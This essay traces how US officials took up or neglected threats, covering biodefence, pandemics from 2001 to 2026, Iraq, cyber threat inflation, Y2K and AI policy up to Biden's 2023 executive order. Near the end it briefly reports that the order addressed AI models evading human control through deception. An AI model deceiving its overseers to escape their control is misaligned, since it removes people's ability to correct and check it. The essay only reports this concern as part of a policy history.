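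The interest that the terrorism label had attracted declined when no further attack came. By fiscal 2020 the emergency grants had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half their 2002 value after inflation. Local health departments also lost as much as 24 per cent of their budgets over a decade, according to a 2019 estimate quoted in an article on the website of UCSF, a medical university. Some of that loss must have come from the 2008 financial crisis, which left cities and states with less to spend on everything.

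### The flu strategy of 2005

George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic flu on 1 November 2005. He asked Congress for $7.1 billion in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives Requesting Funds* (2005). The Office of Management and Budget (2005) allotted $6.242 billion of this, or 88 per cent, to stockpiling drugs and vaccines and developing new ones, and $251 million to detecting outbreaks abroad. The largest item in the White House's *Safeguarding America Against Pandemic Influenza* (2005) was $2.8 billion for growing vaccine in cell cultures, which could be faster than using eggs.

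Bush's $7.1 billion request included only $100 million for state preparations, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *$7.1B plan to fight flu outlined*. Earlier that year, federal auditors had warned in GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* that vaccine might be scarce in the first months of a pandemic, and that hospitals might have to turn whole sections into isolation wards without enough staff to run them. Bush's request did far more to address the vaccine shortage than the strain on hospitals.

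Congress acted quickly by its own standards, but not smoothly. Two days after Bush's speech, Senate Republican leaders gave up a plan to add $3.95 billion for flu to a budget bill, according to California Healthline's *Senate Leaders Consider Funding Mechanism for Pandemic Flu Plan*. Congress later provided $6.1 billion in emergency funds for fiscal 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). That was 86 per cent of the request, and it arrived much sooner than ordinary budget money would have.

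Bush had returned from his summer holiday with *The Great Influenza*, but the H5N1 bird flu virus and Hurricane Katrina were larger influences that autumn. H5N1 had killed six people in Hong Kong in 1997, and Lister (2005), in *Pandemic Influenza*, reported more than 120 later infections by November 2005. None of the dead were American, but the virus had just reached birds in Europe. Katrina flooded New Orleans at the end of August, and the administration drew heavy criticism for its slow response. Route Fifty's *Bush sets strategy for dealing with flu pandemic* (2005) described the failures over Katrina as "still fresh" when Bush announced the plan.

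Bird flu probably explains the strategy's subject, and Katrina probably explains some of its urgency. The health department had drafted its flu plan a year before the hurricane, so Katrina can't have started the work. But Katrina showed the White House what happens to a president who is unprepared for a disaster that experts have predicted. If this is right, a focusing event can win attention for an unrelated threat, provided officials have a plan ready and someone to present it. Bush had the draft plan and a special assistant for biological defence policy, Rajeev Venkayya, who briefed the press on the strategy, according to Time.

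Some of what the money bought was still in place fifteen years later. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* credits flu research with speeding up the mRNA technology behind the first Covid-19 vaccines. A law that Bush signed in 2006 allowed the government to contract with several vaccine makers at once in 2020. The staff and planning did not last as well. Hot Air's *Inside America's two-decade failure to prepare for coronavirus* (2020), a repost of a Politico investigation, describes agencies slowly abandoning their pandemic work. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security shelved more than a decade of work modeling how outbreaks affect the economy.

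Knauer (2022), in *The Federal Response to COVID-19*, found that the government still had hundreds of pages of pandemic plans at the start of 2020, some of which the Trump administration had revised in 2017 and 2018. But even a recent plan may be of little use to an official who has never practised using it.

### The office created after Ebola

In March 2014, the first reported Ebola cases in Guinea set off "a mad scramble" in the Obama White House, according to *How Trump Gutted Obama’s Pandemic-Preparedness Systems* (Tracy, 2020). Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding that December. Obama later set up a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense on the NSC staff so that one office would follow outbreaks at home and abroad. In CommPRO's *Missing the Opportunity for a Whole of Government Response*, Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, described its job as being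 "the smoke alarm".

Obama's staff tried to pass on what they had learned by taking Trump's incoming team through a pandemic exercise a week before the 2017 inauguration and leaving a playbook of questions to ask and decisions to make early. Just Security (2020) lists thirty members of the new team who attended. About two-thirds had left the government by the time Covid-19 arrived. In May 2017 Ron Klain, who had coordinated the Ebola response, predicted that Trump's security team would one day have to discuss "a catastrophe of historic proportions" with the president (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, *Biodefense in Crisis*, 2021).

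Trump's first budget proposed cutting $277 million from pandemic work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but Congress refused. On 7 May 2018 the White House asked to cancel another $252 million in leftover Ebola funds. The same day Luciana Borio, who handled medical preparedness on the NSC staff, told a conference that pandemic flu was the top health security concern and that she feared the country was not ready. The next day John Bolton, the new national security adviser, removed the directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, and merged its work into a larger office that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

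People have argued about that merger ever since. In early 2020 the Washington Post's fact-checkers, quoted by KFF Health News, wrote that "dueling opinion articles" in their newspaper had confused several readers. Cameron and other critics said the government had lost its early warning system. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, replied that combining three overlapping offices had made the staff stronger because experts on related dangers could work together. He also thought the NSC had become bloated under Obama.

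In Morrison's favour, Trump issued a national biodefence strategy four months after the merger, and the NSC did hear about the new coronavirus early. If the directorate's main job was to give early warning, its absence probably mattered little. The critics have a better case about the response that should have followed. Nobody replaced Ziemer, the only senior official who worked full time on pandemics, and the Crimson Contagion exercise of 2019 found confusion over who was in charge. In 6abc's *American Catastrophe*, the physician Dan Hanfling compared the lost office to a conductor who keeps musicians in time. Such an office could not have made the president want tests and masks, but it might have sped up work on them in February 2020.

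### What officials heard in January and February 2020

On 3 January 2020 the director of the CDC learned of the outbreak from Chinese colleagues. He told Alex Azar, the health secretary, who notified the NSC. ABC News later reported an intelligence warning from November 2019, but the Pentagon denied that any such warning existed, and the November date is probably wrong. The President's Daily Brief reportedly covered the virus more than a dozen times in January and February, although an intelligence official disputed the details.

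Azar first raised the virus with Trump by telephone on 18 January. Trump wanted to talk about vaping, which had caused him political trouble. Some officials said Trump dismissed the warning as alarmist, but Azar said the president had never been dismissive. Business Insider reported that Trump was focused on his impeachment trial in the Senate. If so, the trial displaced the virus from his attention.

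Over the next two weeks, the messages in the White House pointed in different directions.

| Date in January | Alarming message | Reassuring message |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Intelligence briefers tell Trump the virus could spread globally | They add that it is not deadly for most people |
| 28 | Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, calls it the biggest security threat Trump will face | By another account, briefers say that people are dying only in China |
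| 29 | The adviser Peter Navarro writes that it could kill more than half a million Americans | Azar tells Trump the epidemic is under control |
| 30 | Azar tells Trump it could become a pandemic | Trump says publicly that it is under control |

O'Brien's warning comes from Bob Woodward's book *Rage*, and Trump told Woodward in May that he didn't remember it. The milder account of the two briefings comes from an unnamed White House official who was answering accusations that Trump had been slow, and whom Connecticut Public (2020) quoted. Both accounts may be selective. Navarro's figure appears in Axios' *10 times Trump and his administration were warned about coronavirus* (2020). His memo reached the NSC and several top officials, but it is unclear whether Trump saw it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Trump administration was warned in January of potential coronavirus crisis*.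 KFF Health News quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of Azar's assurance on 29 January. If these reports are right, Azar told Trump opposite things on consecutive days.

Health experts were also unsure. On 26 January Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, said on the radio that the risk to the United States was very low, though officials had to take the virus seriously. On 7 February Woodward recorded Trump describing the virus as "deadly stuff" that spread through the air, so there is no doubt about what Trump knew by then.

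Within days, the government took the steps it already knew how to take. A task force began meeting daily on 27 January, Azar declared a public health emergency on the 31st, and restrictions on travel from China took effect on 2 February. Other steps took much longer. The CDC sent out faulty test kits. *Signs Missed and Steps Slowed in Trump's Pandemic Response* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published in Khaosod English, reports that the health department and the White House budget office argued over money. A 14 February memo from the health department and the NSC described closing schools and banning large gatherings, but the White House cancelled the meeting where officials planned to present it to Trump.

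Trump signed the first emergency funding of $8.3 billion on 6 March and declared a national emergency on 13 March. *United States response to the COVID-19 pandemic, January–November 2020* records that he put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge six days later. The national emergency came 45 days after O'Brien's reported warning. If infections doubled every five days in that time, they would have doubled nine times, reaching 512 times their January number. The same delay over satellite timing signals might do little harm, because a weakness in the electricity grid doesn't multiply in the meantime.

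### Parker and Stern's explanation

Charles Parker and Eric Stern had studied why the attacks of September 2001 came as a surprise. In *The Trump Administration and the COVID-19 crisis* (2022), they applied the same three kinds of explanation to Covid-19. Evidence for all three is easy to find in the record.

The psychological explanation fits the early hope that the virus would behave like SARS, a related disease that health officials had contained in 2003. The organisational explanation fits the test kits and the fight over money. It also fits Azar's department telling the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to call companies about possible shortages, reportedly because the calls would make the administration look unprepared. The agenda-political explanation fits the impeachment trial, the coming election and Trump's wish to keep China's cooperation on trade.

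As with 2001, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Parker and Stern go further this time, arguing that executive leadership underlies all three and that the president is ultimately responsible for a healthy policy process. The cancelled meeting supports them. But Trump's opponents weren't paying much attention either. HuffPost noted that nobody mentioned the virus at the Democratic presidential debate on 7 February, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that members of Congress did not seriously address it until March. A more attentive president would probably have acted sooner, but perhaps only by weeks.

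Erik Dahl had argued that preventing an attack takes both specific warnings and receptive leaders. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, he called the COVID-19 pandemic an intelligence failure like Pearl Harbor and the September 2001 attacks. By his own test, the comparison with 2001 seems too generous to the leaders in 2020, because the warnings they received were specific and the failure was mostly one of receptiveness. In the summer of 2001, nobody could say where or how al-Qaeda would strike. By late January 2020, scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence, China had closed off a city of eleven million people, and the first American patient was in hospital.

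### An office required by law

Covid-19 has killed more than a million Americans. Joe Biden restored the NSC directorate when he took office in 2021, and at the end of 2022 Congress passed a law requiring a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. This looked like a lasting solution because a president can dissolve an NSC directorate with a memo but cannot repeal a law. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, and took over the work of the White House teams on Covid-19 and mpox, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*.

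The law could not make a president staff the office. Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024) noted that Trump had said in an April 2024 interview that he would probably disband it if he won. In early 2025 his administration chose Gerald Parker, a respected biosecurity expert, to lead it, to the relief of many specialists. In July, STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* reported that he had left. The office had 15 staff at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*.

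The pandemic office stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026, during a very large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration sent Sara Brenner from the health department to lead it and put a second specialist, Rachel Idowu, on the NSC staff. In August, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed the post of coordinator of global health security as vacant. On 30 November, the health secretary named Brenner acting head of the FDA, as ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reported. In early December, it was unclear whether she would also keep the pandemic job.

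Defenders of the changes say the work has moved rather than stopped. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. O'Brien, in *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, blames Biden for neglecting the national stockpile and says that Trump, on his first day back, ordered the NSC to strengthen biosecurity. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* accepts part of this argument, noting that a separate office had split pandemic work from the rest of biodefence and that a reorganisation doesn't by itself mean less preparedness.

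But it also reports that as many as thirty White House staff worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term, and that at times since then nobody has worked on it full time. The general cuts to the NSC don't fully account for this. The NSC's policy staff fell from 186 to under 50 by June 2025, and a proportional cut would have left about eight of the thirty. Work also appears to have slowed. A 2025 executive order gave the White House science office up to 180 days to produce new rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The rules had still not appeared by July 2026, and a former official blamed turnover among the staff who handle the subject.

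The table sets the peaks side by side. They differ too much in kind to add up, but none of the figures held.

| Peak | What it measures | Before | At the peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Emergency grants to state and local health departments | Under $100 million (2001) | About $940 million (2002) | About $675 million (2020) |
| Bird flu, 2005 | Federal money specifically for pandemic flu | None before fiscal 2004 | $6.1 billion in emergency funds (fiscal 2006) | Ordinary annual budgets |
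| Ebola, 2014 | NSC directorate for health security | None | One | Merged in May 2018 |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Staff of the pandemic office | No office | 15 (2024) | None (mid-2025), one (July 2026) |

### What a million deaths bought

Covid-19 did not secure lasting attention by itself, despite being an enormous focusing event. It killed several hundred times as many Americans as the attacks of September 2001, but those attacks led to a new cabinet department that still exists, while the pandemic led to an office of 15 people that lasted about two years. In March 2022 Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not pass the plan. Congress also dropped a proposed Covid-19 commission, modelled on the 9/11 Commission, from the law that created the office.

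Covid-19 was a focusing event in Birkland's sense in March 2020, when most of the country's schools closed within about two weeks. The later waves arguably fit the term less well, because the deaths were spread over several years. The pandemic took over the senior agenda completely that spring but did not keep a place there. This is evidence against the claim that a focusing event is enough for lasting attention, but not against the claim that it brings sudden attention.

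Forgetting seems an unlikely explanation after only five years. Liberties' *Reckoning with National Failure* argues that epidemics have never been part of America's collective memory, and the 1918 flu is a good example, but Americans plainly remember Covid-19 and disagree about what went wrong. In July 2026 the White House spokesperson was still attacking "prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates". Birkland found that attention lasts where organised groups can use an event. After Covid-19, some of the best organised groups drew their lesson from the response rather than the virus, and wanted the government to do less next time.

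South Korea's experience suggests that an outbreak can bring lasting change even if it kills few people. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there. The government raised the rank of its disease control agency's director and changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Both changes outlasted the president who made them. On 27 January 2020, when the country had only a handful of Covid-19 cases, officials called in medical companies, asked them to develop tests and promised fast approval. South Korea is a smaller country with a more centralised health system, so the comparison is rough, but after a brief alarm its officials had given an existing agency powers it could use without first getting the president's attention.

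## Threats that received too much attention

Al-Qaeda, computer attacks and pandemics were real dangers that officials took up late or soon dropped. Officials can also give a threat more attention than the evidence supports, and studies that start from disasters tend to miss these cases. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) uses the term "threat inflation" for attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

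One example is the "missile gap" of around 1960. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had 500 to 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50. The higher figure helped the Air Force's case for taking money from the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later said they learned about three weeks after taking office that the United States was ahead.

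### Iraq after September 2001

Iraq was on the agenda of Bush's war council within days of the September 2001 attacks, although it had no part in them and no stockpiles of banned weapons. Mazarr, in *The Iraq War and Agenda Setting* (2007), explained Iraq's place on the agenda with Kingdon's idea of ready proposals waiting for a problem.

In the 1990s, a group of mostly Republican activists outside government proposed that the United States help Iraqi rebels overthrow Saddam Hussein. In February 1998 they sent Clinton a letter, signed by Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz among others, urging him to make this a priority. That October Congress passed a law offering $97 million in military aid to the Iraqi opposition, but Clinton did little with it.

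Many of the signatories joined the Bush administration in 2001 and still made little progress. The deputies met several times on Iraq between 31 May and 26 July, while also working on al-Qaeda. Their paper, "A Liberation Strategy", proposed aid to rebels and tighter sanctions, but not an invasion.

The attacks gave the activists a problem to attach their proposal to. On 13 September Douglas Feith, an under secretary of defence, gave army planners 72 hours to draft a plan for seizing Iraq's southern oil fields. Two days later, at Camp David, the Pentagon proposed al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Iraq as initial targets. Bush put Iraq off, but his order of 17 September for war in Afghanistan also asked for plans for Iraq. On 21 November he told Rumsfeld to update the Iraq plans.

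Mazarr identifies Wolfowitz and Vice President Cheney as leading policy entrepreneurs, but thinks the most important one may have been Bush. When the president sponsors a proposal, rival departments have nobody to appeal to. A former official told Mazarr that people then care only about "making what he wants happen".

Mazarr also interviewed former officials, from working level to the cabinet, on condition of anonymity. They cast doubt on a well-known account by Paul O'Neill, Bush's first Treasury secretary, who remembered participants in the first NSC meeting, in January 2001, as intent on early action against Iraq. Others who attended, or had spoken to people who did, described a much looser discussion. The former officials also disagreed about what Bush had decided at Camp David. State Department officials left thinking they had stopped the idea of action against Iraq, while Pentagon officials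 thought only the timing was unsettled.

Several interviewees said that Bush's formal briefings on post-war Iraq totaled one hour. Mazarr attributes this to the activists' years of work on a plan in which Iraqis would overthrow Saddam and then govern the country. They still assumed Iraqis would govern after the plan had become an American invasion. This explanation is more specific than wishful thinking, and it shows that a threat can dominate the senior agenda while officials neglect the most important question about it. But the interviewees spoke after the war had gone badly, when they had reason to distance themselves from it.

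Mazarr doesn't claim that agenda-setting alone explains the war. His study has the usual weakness of work based on Kingdon, because he chose a case in which problems, policies and politics all aligned.

The build-up to the war also shows that the press can seem to lead an administration when the administration is supplying its stories. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Iraq was trying to buy tubes for enriching uranium. According to Brito and Watkins, the story relied entirely on unnamed administration officials, and Cheney cited it on television that day. Experts at the Energy Department had concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

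### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

In 2011, Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, told senators that the next Pearl Harbor could be a computer attack that "cripples America's electrical grid" (*Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*, 2016). The comparison was already twenty years old. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced its use from 1991 to 2016 and found that it nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage. Government officials did the most to spread it, often without saying who would attack, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically.

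Brito and Watkins checked the evidence in *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, the former White House coordinator, and Robert Knake. *Cyber War* suggested that the Slammer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States, but the official investigation had found that no malicious software was involved. The book also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, which three separate investigations had traced to soot and dust on insulators. Most of the attacks that Brito and Watkins could verify had only flooded websites with traffic.

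Clarke and Knake had already argued that attackers were probably saving their best weapons for a real war. There is good reason to distrust this argument, because no lack of evidence could count against it. But states do hide such weapons. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, came to light only in June 2010. Brito and Watkins accept Stuxnet as the kind of evidence they wanted, because anyone can examine its code, but they add that it doesn't show how likely an attack on a power grid is.

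Skeptics also suspected commercial motives. Mike McConnell, who had won Bush over in 2007, was a vice president of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton when he wrote in 2010 that the United States was losing a cyber war. His job was a reason to check his warning, but it didn't make the warning false.

In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton argued that worry about cyber catastrophe had distracted the government from another cyber threat, the kind of operation Russia ran against the 2016 election. Their evidence is modest. They acknowledge that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress months earlier that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. It is also unclear whether the people protecting power stations would otherwise have been protecting politicians' emails.

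The attacks of 2026 have weakened the sceptics' case without proving the alarmists right. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that US officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in infrastructure. The device had already played a key part in attacks on American water systems, which changed the water pressure in some towns and led officials to advise residents to boil their water. Hackers also reportedly caused a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider supply. These were physical effects on utilities, so Brito and Watkins's complaint about the evidence is out of date. But the damage was nothing like Pearl Harbor. Nor has AI replaced human attackers, at least in extortion. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the security firm Orange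 Cyberdefense tracked 7,500 extortion hacks in the first nine months of 2026 and found none that AI had run automatically.

The Environmental Protection Agency tried under Biden to make water utilities adopt basic security measures, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Decades of warnings about catastrophe had helped create a military command and several national strategies, but many small utilities still lacked ordinary protection. Officials probably gave too much attention to the most dramatic version of the threat and too little to the routine security work that would have reduced it.

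### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen, a former budget official, to oversee repairs. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion, and the Commerce Department estimated the national total at about $100 billion.

The Y2K computer bug caused very little trouble on 1 January 2000. A system that processed data from American spy satellites failed for several hours, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Problems could have been this few because the repairs to computer systems had worked or because the danger had been small all along.

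Countries that did less to prepare for the Y2K bug help show whether repairs prevented serious failures or the threat was overstated. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States. American officials were worried enough to let embassy staff leave Russia and three other former Soviet republics. All these countries had few failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

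Defenders of the spending have two good replies. Russia depended less on computers, although this hardly applies to South Korea. More importantly, countries that started late benefited from everyone else's work. A large software company's fixes went to its customers in Milan as well as Chicago, and late starters could use others' lists of known faults.

Many small American businesses also made no repairs and opened as usual in January. Comparing them with businesses that did make repairs avoids the differences between countries, but small firms mostly used recent, mass-produced software, while a bank might have relied on programs its own staff had written in the 1970s. The comparisons are therefore fairly good evidence that checking the least important systems was wasteful, but weak evidence about banks, telephone companies and tax agencies, because hardly any of those left their main systems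 unrepaired.

The best evidence on whether the year 2000 computer problem was exaggerated comes from before the deadline. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued a supplier because its cash registers crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. Many organisations also set the clocks on test systems forward to see what would fail. The repairs prevented real harm if the faults they found would have stopped payrolls or telephone calls, but the alarm was exaggerated if most of them would only have printed the wrong date on a letter. Officials trying to prevent any threat could keep similar records, which would help them judge, if nothing happened, whether they had prevented harm or overestimated the threat.

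### Rovner and Drezner on doing less

The year 2000 problem had a fixed date, and Koskinen's council closed within months of it. Few threats leave the agenda so neatly. In *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything* (2024), Daniel Drezner describes how advocates call their issue a national security matter to get attention and money, and the foreign policy establishment adds it to the agenda without removing anything. If everything is on the agenda, he argues, nothing on it is a priority, and the government becomes more likely to miss a genuine threat.

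The evidence that presidents take up new areas more readily than they drop old ones supports him. But officials call far more things "national security" than reach the senior agenda, which has averaged fewer than three items per NSC meeting. Principals have to leave out most matters, whatever their label. The ratchet probably does more harm at lower levels, where each new subject brings more reports and meetings. It also makes the "national security" label less useful to the next person with a warning.

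Drezner's remedies include sorting threats by urgency and publishing an annual scorecard that ranks them, according to Think Global Health. The annual threat assessment already puts threats in order, but that order has been a poor guide to what presidents do. A scorecard would help only if a low rank let officials do less work on a threat. Think Global Health agrees with Drezner that the "security threat" label has been overused, pointing out that decades of applying it to pandemics produced rhetoric but not readiness for Covid-19.

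*Think Small* (Rovner, 2021) responds to President Biden's order for an intelligence estimate on climate change. It argues that intelligence agencies should not ignore new threats but should focus on questions that only secrets can answer, such as what Xi Jinping privately thinks of American climate proposals and who advises him. Scientists already publish most of what anyone knows about the climate and disease, so agencies that summarise their work add little. In the 1990s, for example, the CIA produced environmental studies that duplicated the work of universities and the Environmental Protection Agency.

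This seems right for collecting information, but it creates a problem for warning. In the 2011 survey, senior officials valued classified reports far more than academic work, so if intelligence agencies leave public science to the scientists, somebody else has to bring it to officials' attention. In the case of the satellite timing signals, under Rovner's division of labour, spies would study the criminals' intentions, engineers would study the clocks, and the NSC staff would have to combine the two.

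### When a false alarm is worth the cost

The best reply to all these critics is that officials should accept many false alarms, because a false alarm may waste a few meetings and some money, while a missed catastrophe may kill thousands of people.

A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Let p be the chance of the disaster in the coming year, L the loss if it happens, and e the share of the risk that a response would remove. Let C be the cost of the response, and D the expected harm it does elsewhere, for example by displacing other work. Responding is worthwhile if

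p × e × L > C + D.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, and a $50 million response would remove a fifth of the risk. The response would prevent an expected loss of $200 million (0.01 × 0.2 × $100 billion). If it did no harm elsewhere, it would cover its cost even if the chance of disaster were only 1 in 400. Officials could therefore be right to respond to threats like this even if nearly all of them never led to a disaster.

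The table changes one thing at a time. All the figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Case | Expected loss prevented | Cost of response | Expected harm elsewhere | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| The true chance is 0.1 per cent | 20 | 50 | 0 | −30 |
| The response removes only 1 per cent of the risk | 10 | 50 | 0 | −40 |
| Officials drop work that would have prevented a loss of 300 | 200 | 50 | 300 | −150 |
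| The response has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $20 billion disaster | 200 | 50 | 400 | −250 |

The reply fails in the last four cases. The fourth row matters most when the agenda is full, because a threat can deserve attention but deserve it less than the matter it displaces. Exaggeration does its harm in this case too. If advocates claim a 3 per cent chance when the true figure is 1 per cent, the response seems to prevent an expected loss of $600 million instead of $200 million, and officials will wrongly prefer it to work worth $300 million.

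The fifth row describes Iraq, where the response did far more harm than wasting officials' time. A milder example comes from November 2026, when, according to Wilson, US officials blamed outages that grounded all American air traffic on a rush to fix software flaws that AI had helped to find. The updates may still have been worthwhile despite the disruption.

The calculation also leaves out Betts's point that officials stop listening after too many false alarms, and it is little help when the possible loss is enormous. If L is the end of civilisation, almost any probability justifies a response, and several threats will pass the test at once. Officials then have to compare those threats by how much risk each hour or dollar would remove.

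The argument that missing a real threat is worse than overreacting to a false one is strongest for small first steps, such as making someone responsible for a threat or assigning two analysts to it for six months. These steps take little attention from other work, and the analysts may find that the threat is less likely than anyone feared. The argument is much weaker for a war, or for anything else that would occupy the principals for years.

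## Advanced AI before April 2026

Senior American officials took up advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, mainly because they feared China would get ahead. They also heard that the technology could be dangerous whoever built it, and in October 2023 a presidential order required companies to report on that danger. The order lasted less than fifteen months, while competition with China was on the agenda for years before and after it.

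### A commission on how to win

Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, recalls in CFR's *Transition 2025 Series* that he held Congress's first hearings on AI in about 2017 and expected to discuss driverless cars. Soon afterwards, the first Trump administration rewrote the national security and defence strategies around great-power rivalry. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, traces the policy of competing with China to those documents, though he doubts that Trump himself was fully convinced.

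Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. The law required its members to consider how "to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for the country's security, as Chinascope quotes it. This mandate was based on the assumption that the United States needed more AI, so the commissioners were unlikely to conclude that AI itself was the main danger. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and the fifteen members listed in its *Final Report Executive Summary* included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. These members understood the technology well, but their companies stood to gain if the government spent more on it.

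Their final report, in March 2021, ran to 750 pages and warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It discussed unreliable systems and AI-assisted biological weapons, but its main demands concerned speed and money. According to Peterson (2021), the commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. Defense One (2021) reported that they also wanted a White House technology council chaired by the vice president.

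The commission could only make recommendations, and its members knew they would have to persuade people in power to adopt them. They did fairly well in Congress, which had already put several of their proposals into a defence policy bill, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. Biden didn't create the council, but Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, joined his White House staff to work on technology and national security.

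### How AI reached Jake Sullivan

Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser for all four years. In Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025), he says he came to see technology's importance while working on Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and studied it during his years out of government, so he didn't need an analyst's warning to interest him in it. When he returned in 2021, he created the NSC's first directorate for technology and national security. AI therefore had staff responsible for it, and the official who controlled the principals' agenda already wanted it to get attention.

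Sullivan still had to protect time for long-term work. He told Schneider, in *Jake Sullivan*, that the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the war in Ukraine, the Middle East and a Chinese spy balloon all competed with it. He credits staff who did only long-term work and would bang on his door and say "Jake, don't forget". He wonders whether he should have delegated more of the crises.

In autumn 2022, intelligence officials told Biden there was a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if its lines in Ukraine collapsed, and national security adviser Jake Sullivan's team rehearsed possible responses in the Situation Room. Despite this scare, the administration issued its first broad controls on selling advanced computer chips to China on 7 October. The controls stayed on the agenda, probably because staff had already done most of the work and Sullivan wanted them.

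Sullivan also says that he began planning in 2022 for AGI, the human-level AI in RAND's later games. According to Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies met in the Situation Room and took the roles of the United States and China to see how a race might unfold. The details are secret, so the public has only his word for how seriously the participants took the exercise. His early interest in the race is better documented, because in September 2022 he said publicly that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

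His sources were unusual for a security official. He met the heads of the leading AI companies, and their staff came to the White House to present what their systems could do. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that demonstrations "definitely made an impression" on him, more than descriptions of the same abilities did. He thinks officials overvalue secret information, especially on technology, where the most useful facts are often public. If he is right, the agencies that write the President's Daily Brief have less of an advantage in warning about AI than they had with al-Qaeda.

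### Chip controls before ChatGPT

The October 2022 export controls required a licence to export the most powerful chips for training AI and the machines that make them. The stated danger was that China's armed forces and intelligence services would use the chips against the United States and its allies. The Commerce Department ran the controls, and the NSC staff pushed for them from the White House. Sullivan called the approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest.

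Chip controls suited the senior agenda because they were a ready proposal, in Kingdon's sense. The first Trump administration had already blocked China from buying the most advanced Dutch chip-making machines, so Biden officials had a precedent and knew which agency would act. They still left a gap in their rules by mistake. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, slowed the connections on one model to get under the limit and sold it to China until the Biden administration closed the gap a year later.

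OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about eight weeks after the controls. Sullivan said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that he and his colleagues were already convinced that AI would transform almost everything and that computing power was central to it. The dates support him, since public excitement about chatbots came too late to have put the contest with China on the agenda.

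### The order of October 2023

ChatGPT drew President Biden's attention to AI, mostly through his domestic and science advisers. In the spring of 2023, aides showed him how it could turn a court ruling on the Delaware River into lyrics in the style of Bruce Springsteen. Before the meeting ended, he reminded them that AI should be a top priority, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. In May, Vice President Harris and other officials, including Sullivan, met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for two hours. Biden dropped in and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", SecurityWeek reported.

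Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, a few months after watching *Mission: Impossible*. The order named dangers ranging from fraud, discrimination and lost jobs to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also covered a danger from AI itself, that models might evade human control by deception. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was probably more than any model had used at the time.

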